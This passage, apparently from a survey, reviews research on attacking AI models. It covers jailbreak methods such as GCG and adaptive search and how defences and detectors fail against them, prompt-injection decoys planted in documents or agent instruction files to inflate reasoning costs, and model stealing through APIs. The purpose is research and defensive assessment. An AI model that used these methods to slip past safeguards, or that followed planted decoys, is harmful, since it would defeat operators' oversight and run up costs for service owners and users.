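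The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on what the service reveals. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom, Athalye and Lin, 2018) measured this on a large image classifier, using attacks that aimed for a particular wrong class. With full probabilities, the attacks succeeded on 99.2% of images, at a median of 11,550 queries per image. With only the scores of the top answers, they succeeded on 93.6%, at 49,624 queries. With only labels, they succeeded on 90% but needed about 2.7 million queries. Withholding the probabilities therefore increased the number of queries more than 200 times but did not stop the attack. A service that monitors its traffic should notice millions of nearly identical images from one customer.

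All these experiments fed files straight into a model. When a model sees through a camera, angle, distance and light vary, and any of these changes could spoil a small alteration. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues therefore searched for a pattern that worked across many photographs of the same stop sign, and confined it to a few black and white stickers. The classifier mistook the stickered sign for a chosen speed limit sign in 100% of photographs from fixed positions and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. However, the researchers knew the classifier's parameters and had trained it themselves on American road signs. A real car combines many frames and often uses other sensors, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a production vehicle would fail to stop.

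### From pixels to prompts

Text can't be changed faintly the way an image can, so an attacker can't simply follow the gradient. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues solved this problem with a method called GCG, which uses gradients only to shortlist promising token swaps, then tries them and keeps the best. The resulting string looks like nonsense but makes a model more likely to comply with a forbidden request. Strings they built on open models also worked on some closed ones. At least one of several strings worked for 66% of requests on Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude 2.

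The search is slow, with GCG taking 500 steps of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries in all, to produce a string of 20 tokens, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). People often do better than automated search by trial and error, though rarely with images. In a contest that Nasr and colleagues ran with over 500 participants, the entrants collectively succeeded in every case from a selected set of defences and tasks, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. The contest compared the combined results of many people with those of one program, so it doesn't show how well one person would do.

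Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, compared five families of human-written jailbreaks on seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, all small enough to run on a good desktop computer. They wrote 50 prompts per family and collected one reply to each prompt from each model. Disguised wording, such as codes and ciphers, produced at least some harmful content in 62.3% of replies across the seven models. The rate was 53.4% for hypothetical or fictional framing, 14.0% for role-play, 8.0% for claims to override the model's instructions, and 7.7% for plain requests.

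The headline figure has limitations. Only 7.1% of the replies to disguised requests counted as fully harmful, and most of the rest were partial or hedged. One of the seven tested language models graded all the replies, including its own, from the first 500 characters of each. When a non-expert checked some of the grades, the harm rates were much lower. A cruder rule that looked for stock refusal phrases made Llama-3.1-8B the weakest model, at 40.8%, compared with 18.4% under the language model's grading. Part of the difference arose because the rule recognised refusals with straight apostrophes but missed those with curly ones.

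Rankings of attacks can be just as fragile. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on three open models and reversed the order of two methods only by changing the number and arrangement of attempts.

Attackers can again use faint changes against models that accept pictures or sound. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2018 that they could alter a recording almost inaudibly so that DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser, transcribed any phrase they chose. Every attempt succeeded, but they knew the model's parameters and supplied the sound as a file. In *Are Aligned Neural Networks Adversarially Aligned?* (2023), Carlini and colleagues altered pictures to steer the output of early open models that accepted both images and text. This worked easily at a time when automated text-only attacks were still unreliable.

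Researchers have since published many variations. In the taxonomy of Iyer and colleagues, 61 of 507 entries get round defences built only for text, and the single entry for adversarial changes to images covers 126 distinct attacks. Only one of the three main benchmarks in their audit covers this route, and only partly, so comparable success rates for current commercial models are scarce.

### Tests of current models

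Small open models are a poor guide to the systems most people use. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tests attacks on three much stronger Anthropic models through their ordinary API. An uncensored open model wrote the attacks, starting from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful.

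| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises and templates, per attempt | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, per request | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search over several rounds, per request | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fixed disguises, the most successful type of attack on the small models, hardly ever worked here. Even the stricter figure of 7.1% from Niloy and Rahaman is about 40 times the rate for Opus 4.8. The prompts and judges differ too much to treat that ratio as a measurement, but large developers seem to have blocked most attacks of this type. Attacks that respond to the model's refusals remain a problem.

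Fable 5.1 did worse than the older Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which could account for some of the gap, but Anthropic's own tests also suggest that the newer model does worse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with extra cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. In its evaluation of the 5.1 models, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Over longer conversations, it did about as well as Mythos 5.

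Some of Fable 5's advantage came from empty replies, which it returned to 44% of the attacks in the two families that Franco ran on all three models, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attacks that drew a reply, adaptive search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. An operator may be content with empty replies, since they harm nobody, but a system that never replied would have an attack success rate of 0%. The success rate is therefore more informative alongside the share of innocent requests that the same system does not answer, which Franco did not measure.

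The choice of judge also matters for strong models. Across the same two families, the rate for Opus 4.8 would be 10.39% if one judge's vote were enough and 1.37% if all five had to agree. Fable 5 was the most robust at every threshold, but the order of the other two models flipped at the lenient end.

OpenAI reports that its newer GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose the attacks, and the results can't be compared with Franco's. They also measure only the model's own refusals, while separate classifiers check the traffic and other staff and software look for abuse afterwards. OpenAI also says it retests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which guards against the return of old weaknesses, and runs new automated attacks.

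### Adversarial training and its price

The most durable defence for image models is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network while they train it. For each batch of pictures, the software first searches for the worst change δ within the limit ε, then adjusts the weights θ to get the altered pictures right. In symbols, it looks for the θ that minimises the average over the training data of

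max L(θ, x + δ, y), with no entry of δ larger than ε,

where y is the correct label. A search of ten steps, a common choice, makes training roughly ten times as expensive. Engineers also have to know when to stop. As *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes, accuracy on attacked test pictures can peak partway through and then fall, even while the network keeps improving on its training pictures.

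Researchers compare the results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every network against the same four automated attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 186 of the leaderboard's entries, published between 2018 and 2024, and measured how much accuracy on unaltered images each network had lost. The table shows averages for the three tracks that limit how much each pixel value can change. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

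| Test set and largest change | Networks | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct under attack | Accuracy lost against a normally trained network of the same or similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the collection classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28% under attack. The best normally trained network classified 99.5% of unaltered pictures correctly. The robust network therefore made 64 mistakes per 1,000 unaltered pictures instead of 5, and an attacker could still raise that to about 247. Whether the added robustness justifies the extra mistakes depends on how often the model is attacked. It may for a filter that constantly receives hostile uploads, but there is little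 reason to accept them in a photo album.

The comparison with similar designs is approximate because Bunzel had to match about half of the networks to a related design instead of an identical one. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14.0 points. Small differences at the top of the leaderboard also deserve little weight. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different CIFAR-10 network in first place. Its own test, which uses a quarter of the pictures and one fewer attack, gives scores about half a point higher than the official ones.

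Adversarial training protects against the kind of change used in training. A network that withstands faint changes to every pixel may still misclassify an image with a bold sticker on it. For language models, searching for adversarial inputs during training is also much harder, and at roughly 256,000 queries per attack, developers could not repeat the search for every training example. They have often trained on a fixed collection of known attacks instead, which is a much weaker form of adversarial training.

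### Why fixed tests mislead

Defences have often passed their designers' tests and then failed when other people tested them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. For example, a defence might round every pixel value before classification. A tiny change to a pixel then usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Images that fool the model still exist, but a standard attack can't use the gradient to find them.

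Athalye and colleagues found ways around defences that kept attackers from calculating a useful gradient. Where a defence used rounding or a similar step, they ran the real defence to get the model's answer but used a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient. Where a defence added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many runs. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, under the conditions that each defence's developers had set. Adversarial training held up as well as its developers had claimed.

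Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers forgot this lesson when they moved on to language models. They took 12 recent defences, most of which had been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero, and attacked each with a method chosen to suit it. Their automated attacks repeatedly propose inputs, score the defended model's responses and revise the most promising candidates. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand to rule out mistakes by the automatic scorer.

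Two of the 12 defenses mark trusted text or repeat the user's request to keep the model on its task. They held the attack success rate to as low as 1% against a benchmark's fixed attacks, but adaptive search raised it above 95%. The success rate against a model trained to ignore planted instructions rose from 2% to 96%. Of four separate detectors that screen inputs, three let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

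Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request. If the model takes the same actions again, MELON flags an attack, since only planted text could have prompted them. Adaptive search beat this defence 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the check, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

These percentages are success rates for whole searches, with feedback from the defended system at every round, so they overstate how often one message from a stranger would succeed. They also come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors still stop unsophisticated attackers, but their experiment gives reason to doubt that a low success rate for known attacks means a defence is safe against new ones. Franco's results show the same gap. Adaptive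 search succeeded about 50 times as often on Opus 4.8 as fixed disguises did, so a test with only the disguises would have made the model look almost immune to attack.

The same caution applies to a figure in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), which reports that Anthropic's updated classifier for Fable 5 blocks one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". That technique had led to US export controls on the model. The figure is good evidence that the repair works against this technique, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would block new ones.

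### How much effort an attack takes

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Developers can fairly reply that they are trying to make attacks harder. Several now combine training the model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers that check inputs and outputs, and monitoring that can lead to a closed account, so an attack has to get past all of them at once.

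The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of malicious requests. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system. Jailbreaking the later one took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

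Two systems and one topic are a small sample, and biological misuse is among the most heavily defended topics. Other requests often got through much more easily on the same model. Companies also differ widely. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks* says jailbreaking takes about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and about five hours for others. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Its testers attribute the better results to the work that companies put into their safeguards. That work protects open-weight models much less, because anyone can download their parameters, remove the refusal training and switch off the other safeguards.

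*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, measures in dollars the effort needed to jailbreak a model. It describes a toolkit that automatically combines known techniques and sends several hundred thousand prompts to four models, on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber topics, among others. FAR.AI counts an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a topic area. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that an attacker would need to spend more than $14,000 to find one this way. Finding one cost less than $300 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

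FAR.AI's result is consistent with the hundreds of successes that Franco recorded against Fable 5. Franco counted individual requests across many everyday kinds of harm, while FAR.AI looked for a reusable method of getting answers on the most closely guarded topics. A model can answer scattered harmful requests even if no such method works on it.

The dollar figures depend on the method of calculation. The simplest method divides total spending by the number of jailbreaks found. If testers spend $10,000 and find 200, the average is $50. But if all 200 are small variations on one lucky discovery, an attacker starting from nothing might have to spend far more than $50 to find the first. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore separately estimates the cost of finding a single jailbreak. It also gives the error rates of the automatic judge. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge missed 24.7% of the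 replies that people had labelled as successes, so that model may be cheaper to break than the figures indicate.

Skilled people with better access can do what the toolkit could not. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 states that the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours. The testers had extensive grey-box access, which ordinary customers lack. The $14,000 estimate is therefore best read as the price of a low-effort, automated search using public techniques. FAR.AI itself says expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models.

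Outside the laboratory, people can disagree about whether an attack on a model succeeded. SecurityWeek reported that someone claimed a jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after its release and that Anthropic disputed it. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, and says it has found no evidence of a "critical" one for Fable 5.1. A shared scale would make such disputes easier to settle, though outsiders would have more reason to trust the ratings if developers didn't rate their own models.

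Hours and dollars measure only the effort of discovering an attack for the first time. The 10-minute attack in the British test was quick because someone else had already found and published the weakness. A company that hosts its own model can block a jailbreak once it circulates, but nobody can block it in copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

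## Laboratory tests of inputs that make a model slower, costlier or less accurate

An energy-latency attack can harm a service by making its replies slower or more expensive, even if the answers stay the same. Other attacks add irrelevant text to the input so that the model makes more mistakes, though the attacker doesn't choose which ones.

### Why some requests cost more than others

Most image classifiers rescale every picture to the same size and then do nearly the same calculations on it, but a language model's workload depends on the text. Software first splits the input into tokens, and familiar words need fewer tokens than odd strings. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a 16-letter word that takes four tokens when spelled correctly and seven after one typing error. The model then writes its reply one token at a time, with another pass through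 the network for each, until it produces a token that marks the end. A ten-word question therefore takes much more computation if the answer is ten pages long than if it is one word.

Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Providers often hide these steps from the user but still charge for them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

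κ(L_input + L_reasoning + L_answer),

where each L is a number of tokens and κ is the cost of one token. This is a simplification. The model relates each new token to all the earlier ones, so very long replies cost more per token than short ones, and providers generally charge more for output than for input.

Suppose an application sends 100,000 requests, each producing 500 output tokens, at $10 per million output tokens. The total is 50 million tokens, which costs $500. If an attacker stretches every reply to 10,000 tokens, the same requests produce a billion tokens and cost $10,000. If the attack reaches only 1% of the requests, the bill is $595.

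### Sponge examples

Shumailov and colleagues used the term "sponge example" for an input that makes a model use as much energy or time as possible. They kept the inputs at a fixed length, so any increase had to come from the content. They started with a pool of random texts, scored each by the energy or time it took to process, combined and altered the highest-scoring tenth, and repeated the cycle. The white-box version of this method estimated the scores from the model's internals, while the black-box version needed only measurements of time or energy.

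On four translation models, the resulting inputs used 4 to 31 times as much energy as ordinary text of the same length. On two quick tests of language understanding, the factor was 1.1 to 2.2, so the often-quoted factor of 30 applies only to the most vulnerable translators. Image classifiers used just 1–3% more energy. The attack was also much weaker when the attacker couldn't query the target. Inputs developed on one translator and sent to three others raised energy use on the same kind of processor by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8, about as much as random strings did.

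They also tested a live service, Microsoft Azure's translator, with inputs of 50 characters. Response times rose from an average of 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. The 6,000-fold increase is so large partly because the baseline is tiny, but users would notice a six-second delay. The experiments to find these inputs used about 200,000 queries. Inputs that had worked once lost their effect when repeated, probably because the service had stored the answers, but new variants still worked.

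Researchers have since extended the idea to other systems. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) covers attacks on object detectors and on networks that adjust their workload to the input. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes a version in which the attacker corrupts some of the training data so that the trained model wastes energy on unaltered inputs. In language models, output length matters most for energy use and delay. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites work that found both to be directly proportional to output length. Several attacks lengthen replies by making the end-of-reply token less likely.

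### Making reasoning models overthink

Attacks on earlier models often produced obviously bloated replies, but a reasoning model can waste tokens in hidden reasoning steps. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) used indirect prompt injection solely to waste tokens. They planted a decoy problem in documents that an application retrieves, and the model worked through the decoy in its reasoning before answering the user's real question.

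Problems that people find hard don't always make good decoys. Across three models, problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took an average of 8,923 reasoning tokens, while a Sudoku took 21,080. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models reason longest when a task has many small steps they can check and redo.

The table shows the results for seven of nine models, without and with the decoy. One set of questions is about short encyclopaedia passages, and in the other, the model has to solve a murder mystery from a long story.

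| Model | Passages: reasoning tokens | Passages: correct | Mysteries: reasoning tokens | Mysteries: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 160 → 7,440 | 100% → 100% | 1,300 → 7,710 | 74% → 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 220 → 4,450 | 100% → 100% | 380 → 710 | 58% → 52% |
| o3-mini | 140 → 4,900 | 100% → 100% | 650 → 4,920 | 60% → 50% |
| GPT-5 | 150 → 2,940 | 100% → 99% | 1,030 → 5,770 | 80% → 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 160 → 6,120 | 97% → 97% | 1,180 → 5,680 | 58% → 66% |
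| Claude 3.7 | 140 → 2,870 | 97% → 98% | 670 → 1,810 | 80% → 66% |
| Mistral | 260 → 3,490 | 99% → 98% | 800 → 3,980 | 68% → 60% |

The headline figure, a 46-fold increase, is for o1 on the passages. But o1 wrote 6,300 to 7,300 extra tokens on each of the five question sets in the study. The multiple is largest where the model would otherwise have done almost no reasoning, so the number of added tokens is a better guide to the cost.

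Kumar and colleagues describe the attack as preserving accuracy. That is nearly true for the passages, although Grok, which the table omits, fell from 100% to 90%. On the mysteries, eight of the nine models did worse, and the average loss across all nine was 5.6 points. There were apparently only 50 mysteries, so one model's loss of a few points means little. On the other two multi-step tasks, the average loss was under two points. The decoy probably lowers accuracy slightly on hard questions.

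The same trick worked on coding agents when the decoy was in an instruction file that the agents read before starting. Reasoning tokens rose by a factor of 4.3 for OpenAI's Codex, 2.8 for Anthropic's Claude Code, and 12.7 for OpenCode running the open model Kimi K2.6. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 17, but the highest figure in its results table is 12.7. All the finished programs still passed their tests. Claude Code's visible output also grew, from about 2,500 tokens to 10,500, so counting only its reasoning tokens understates the added cost.

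Liu and colleagues tested an attack carried out by the user. They trained a model to write short, natural-sounding questions that lead other models into very long reasoning. To keep training practical, they predicted the length of the reasoning from the target model's internal state instead of waiting for it to finish. Across ten models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the questions led to an average of 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as many as ordinary questions. Kumar and colleagues tried this attack on o1 and measured an increase of only about 1.1 times. The two results don't contradict each other, because Kumar and colleagues used the attack to disrupt questions about retrieved documents, which it wasn't designed to do.

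*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies robots that read text in their surroundings. It finds that added text reliably slows the model down only if the text suggests that the situation calls for careful reasoning.

Newer models are not more resistant. Under the same decoy attack, Claude 3.7 wrote 1,710 reasoning tokens and the much newer Fable 5 wrote about 3,900. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote 2,180 and GPT-5 about 3,600.

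### Irrelevant text and wrong answers

The best-known experiment on distracting text is CatAttack, which Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*. They added one of three sentences to maths problems: general financial advice, a fact about cats, or a question suggesting a wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 got 1.5% of the problems wrong without the added sentences and 4.5% with them, counting a problem as wrong if any of the three sentences led to a mistake. For a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, the rate rose from 2.8% to 8.0%.

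This apparent tripling is weak evidence because the combined figure gives the model three chances to fail. With an error rate of 1.5%, three independent tries would include at least one mistake 4.4% of the time even with no added text. For the smaller model, the figure would be about 8.2%. A fair baseline would be somewhat lower because real mistakes cluster on hard problems. The results for single sentences are more informative. On R1, the suggested answer multiplied errors by 2.0, but it is hardly irrelevant text. The financial advice multiplied errors by 1.7, and the cat fact had no effect.

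Later experiments found larger effects with text written to suit each problem. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate economics problems, with and without a passage that looked relevant but wasn't needed. Without the passage, the models got 41.3% of answers wrong on average, ranging from 16.6% for the best model to 72.6% for the worst. The passage raised the average to 53.6%. All but one of the models did worse, and the exception, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by only 0.2 points. Reasoning models lost about as much accuracy as the others. Asking for an explanation improved accuracy overall but didn't reduce the loss caused by the passage. On average, the models rated the problems with the passage as easier.

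In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) ran eleven tests with unrelated documents, old chats or look-alike text that a language model had written for each question. The table shows the share of questions each model failed on one of these tests, a set of very hard science questions.

| Model | No added text | Unrelated document | Look-alike text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.6% | 28.0% | 30.2% |
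| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 18.4% | 23.5% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 28.7% | 31.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.8% | 24.7% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.0% | 48.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3% | 60.1% | 39.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 70.0% | 82.6% | 72.6% |

Lee and colleagues report a performance drop of up to 80%. That figure comes from the weakest model and depends on their use of the harmonic mean to average the eleven scores. A single very low score can pull the harmonic mean down, and this model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, its drop is about 45%, which is still serious. The rises in the table don't depend on the averaging.

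More reasoning sometimes improves accuracy, but it also raises cost. *DAGGER* (2026) added distracting details to maths problems in Bangla. One small standard model's error rate rose from 46.3% to 87.0%. Reasoning models lost less accuracy, 14 to 20 points, but used about five times as many tokens as the standard models. But in tests by Lee and colleagues, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy, so using more tokens does not reliably help.

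### Who pays and who waits

Under metered pricing, the provider charges for each token, so an attacker who sends expensive questions from their own account pays for them. The attack makes more sense when someone else holds the account. If the online shop's assistant reads a web page with a decoy in it, the shop pays for the extra reasoning. An attacker can also run up the bill of anyone who offers a free chat page built on a metered model, or of the owner of a stolen key. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call attacks on the victim's budget "denial-of-wallet".

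At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, GPT-5's output for 100,000 questions like those in another of Kumar and colleagues' tests would normally cost about $600. It would cost about $3,650 if every retrieved document contained the decoy. The shop would see the larger bill but couldn't find the cause by reading the answers.

A user on a flat subscription pays the same fee however much computation the model does. The provider pays for the extra computation, or the application's operator does if it rents the model by the token. An attacker can therefore impose costs well above the subscription fee.

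Hostile requests that produce long replies also delay other customers, because requests share processors and memory. Liu and colleagues simulated a service in which 10% of requests were hostile and no reply could exceed 32,000 tokens. The hostile requests took up 64.3% of the computing time, and the service handled only about half as much ordinary work. That share implies that each hostile request took about 16 times as long as an ordinary one. If each had taken only six or seven times as long, in line with the difference in token counts, the share would have been 40–44%.

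### Limits and the long tasks they interrupt

An output cap is the simplest defence. With a cap of 2,000 tokens, the 100,000 requests in the example can't cost more than $2,000 in output. But the Olympiad problems took over 8,000 reasoning tokens on average, so the same cap would cut off many legitimate attempts to solve them. The customer might then pay for 2,000 tokens of unfinished reasoning and get no answer. A cap works best when it fits the task. A low one is enough for an assistant that looks up refunds but not for a coding agent.

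Shumailov and colleagues suggest measuring the time or energy that normal inputs need before deployment, then stopping any request that goes far beyond it. Such a limit protects a phone's battery, but a driverless car needs a safe fallback, such as slowing to a stop, rather than just an error message. Time is also an unreliable measure of a request's difficulty, since time and energy sometimes differed by a factor of ten between two similar servers in the team's tests. During an attack, every request slows down, so a strict time limit would start to cut off honest ones.

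Limiting the number of requests each customer can make does little against these attacks, because they make each request more expensive without making requests more frequent. A limit on each customer's tokens or spending is better, though an attacker can open several accounts. Planted text arrives inside honest customers' requests and uses up their quotas, so a spending limit protects them from a large bill but cuts off their service. The limit can also cut off a legitimate customer who has an unusually large amount of work that day.

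Anomaly detection tries to interrupt only suspicious requests. Liu and colleagues designed their questions to look ordinary, and checks on both input and output caught just 1.6% of them. Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial or open-source filters, and none flagged their decoys, which contain nothing forbidden. Monitoring the hidden reasoning seems more promising. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) presents a detector that sorts reasoning into four states to separate runaway loops from normal work, and leaves a case unclassified when no state is more than 50% likely. However, a model solving a planted Sudoku isn't looping, and a detector that measures only length can't distinguish it from a model working on a hard question.

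Kumar and colleagues also had a second model remove irrelevant material from the retrieved documents. This eliminated the extra reasoning caused by decoys woven into the text, but accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, apparently because the filter removed useful facts too. All the accuracies in this test are multiples of 10%, which suggests a very small sample. They also propose setting the reasoning budget from the user's question alone, before the model reads anything untrusted. Planted text then can't raise the budget, but a question that looks easy may turn out to need more work once the model has seen the documents.

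### From one slow request to a slow service

Most of these experiments measure one request at a time. That is useful for estimating cost but gives little evidence of whether a large provider would slow down, because such a provider spreads requests over many machines, stores common answers, and can add capacity or move heavy users to a separate queue. The Azure test avoided straining the service by running at night with one short input at a time, so it couldn't show whether other customers would notice any effect.

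The attacker's share of traffic matters as much as the slowdown per request. If a provider handles 10 million ordinary requests an hour, an attacker needs to send about 1.1 million more to reach the 10% share in Liu and colleagues' simulation. With a limit of 100 requests an hour per account, that would take about 11,000 accounts. For a company that runs its own model and receives 1,000 ordinary requests an hour, 111 hostile requests would make up the same share, and two accounts could send them. Laboratory slowdowns therefore suggest a more direct risk for small operators, and for anyone who pays by the token, than for the largest providers. Measuring how often attackers try this requires field evidence, such as honeypot records.

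## Experiments that exploit what an API reveals or allows

Every reply reveals something about the model, and the API determines how much. Confidence scores, control over wording and the option to train a private copy are useful to customers, but each also gives an attacker information or control that a plain reply would not.

### Confidence scores

In the mid-2010s, several companies let customers upload data, trained a classifier on it and charged for predictions. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) compared five machine learning services. Four of them, including Amazon's and Google's, returned a confidence score along with the predicted class.

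Their simplest attack works on logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. With 20 features, the score is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b)).

The attacker picks the x values and the service returns p. Rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b.

The attacker can calculate the left side, so each reply gives one linear equation in 21 unknowns, the 20 weights and b. Twenty-one replies determine all of them, provided that no equation can be derived from the others. For example, if an input of all zeros scores 0.50, b is 0. If setting only the first feature to 1 raises the score to 0.73, w₁ is about 1.

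Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and at most 113, to copy each two-class model they tried. The copies agreed with the originals on every tested input, and each would have cost less than 10 cents at Google's prices. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not the amount of training data. A 20-feature model could be copied from 21 replies even if it had been trained on a million records.

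They also tested the attacks on live services, using models trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for other people's. On Amazon's service, it took them 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy a model that reads handwritten digits. Decision trees contain no equations to solve, but confidence scores helped there too. Scores often differ between branches, so a score can identify the branch an input has reached, and changing one feature at a time shows where the tree splits. Copying a tree on BigML, another of the services, took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes.

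A copied model can expose the people in its training data. Earlier researchers had reconstructed recognisable faces from a face recognition model, using about 20,600 queries per person. Tramèr and colleagues first copied the model with 41,216 queries and then ran the reconstruction on their copy. They could use the same copy for all 40 people in the data, so they needed about one-twentieth of the queries that attacking each face separately through the API would have taken in total.

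Returning only the predicted class, without confidence scores, can make a model harder to copy but doesn't prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues still copied models to over 99% agreement, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries for neural networks and classifiers with several classes. At Google's minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, copying a small neural network that took 11,125 queries with scores would have cost under $6, and up to about $560 without them. The higher cost would deter a casual user but probably not a competitor.

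Removing the scores would also hurt honest customers. A fraud team that can review only 50 of the 1,000 payments a model flags needs the scores to choose which 50. Rounding the scores to two decimal places is a compromise. At a score of 0.73, it leaves the left side of the equation uncertain by about 0.025 either way. A fraud team wouldn't notice the rounding, but an attacker would need extra queries to average out the error.

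### Token probabilities and a model's hidden width

Language models have far too many parameters for this kind of equation-solving, but their output probabilities still reveal something precise. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. It calculates the scores from a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden state:

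z = W·h.

Here h is the hidden state, z is the list of scores, and W is a table of weights with one row per token. The length of h is the model's width. Early models in Meta's LLaMA family have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

For example, a model with a width of two and a vocabulary of five tokens would output lists of five scores, each a mixture of the same two columns of W. Once an attacker has two lists that aren't multiples of each other, every later list is a mixture of those two. The attacker never sees the hidden state but can find its width by counting how many lists it takes before every new one is a mixture of the earlier ones.

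Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, applied this idea to commercial models. Because computers round numbers, new lists never fit the old ones perfectly, so the researchers measured how much each further direction contributed and looked for a sharp drop. On an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. On GPT-2 Small, nominally 768 wide, it came at 757, and they found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

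No commercial API the researchers knew of returned the model's scores for every token. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the top five tokens and also offered logit bias, a setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely. A customer might use this setting to keep a competitor's name out of advertising copy, but an attacker could use it to lift other tokens into the top five, compare their scores, and assemble the full list over many queries.

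OpenAI gave permission to try the attack on five of its models and confirmed that all five widths were correct.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

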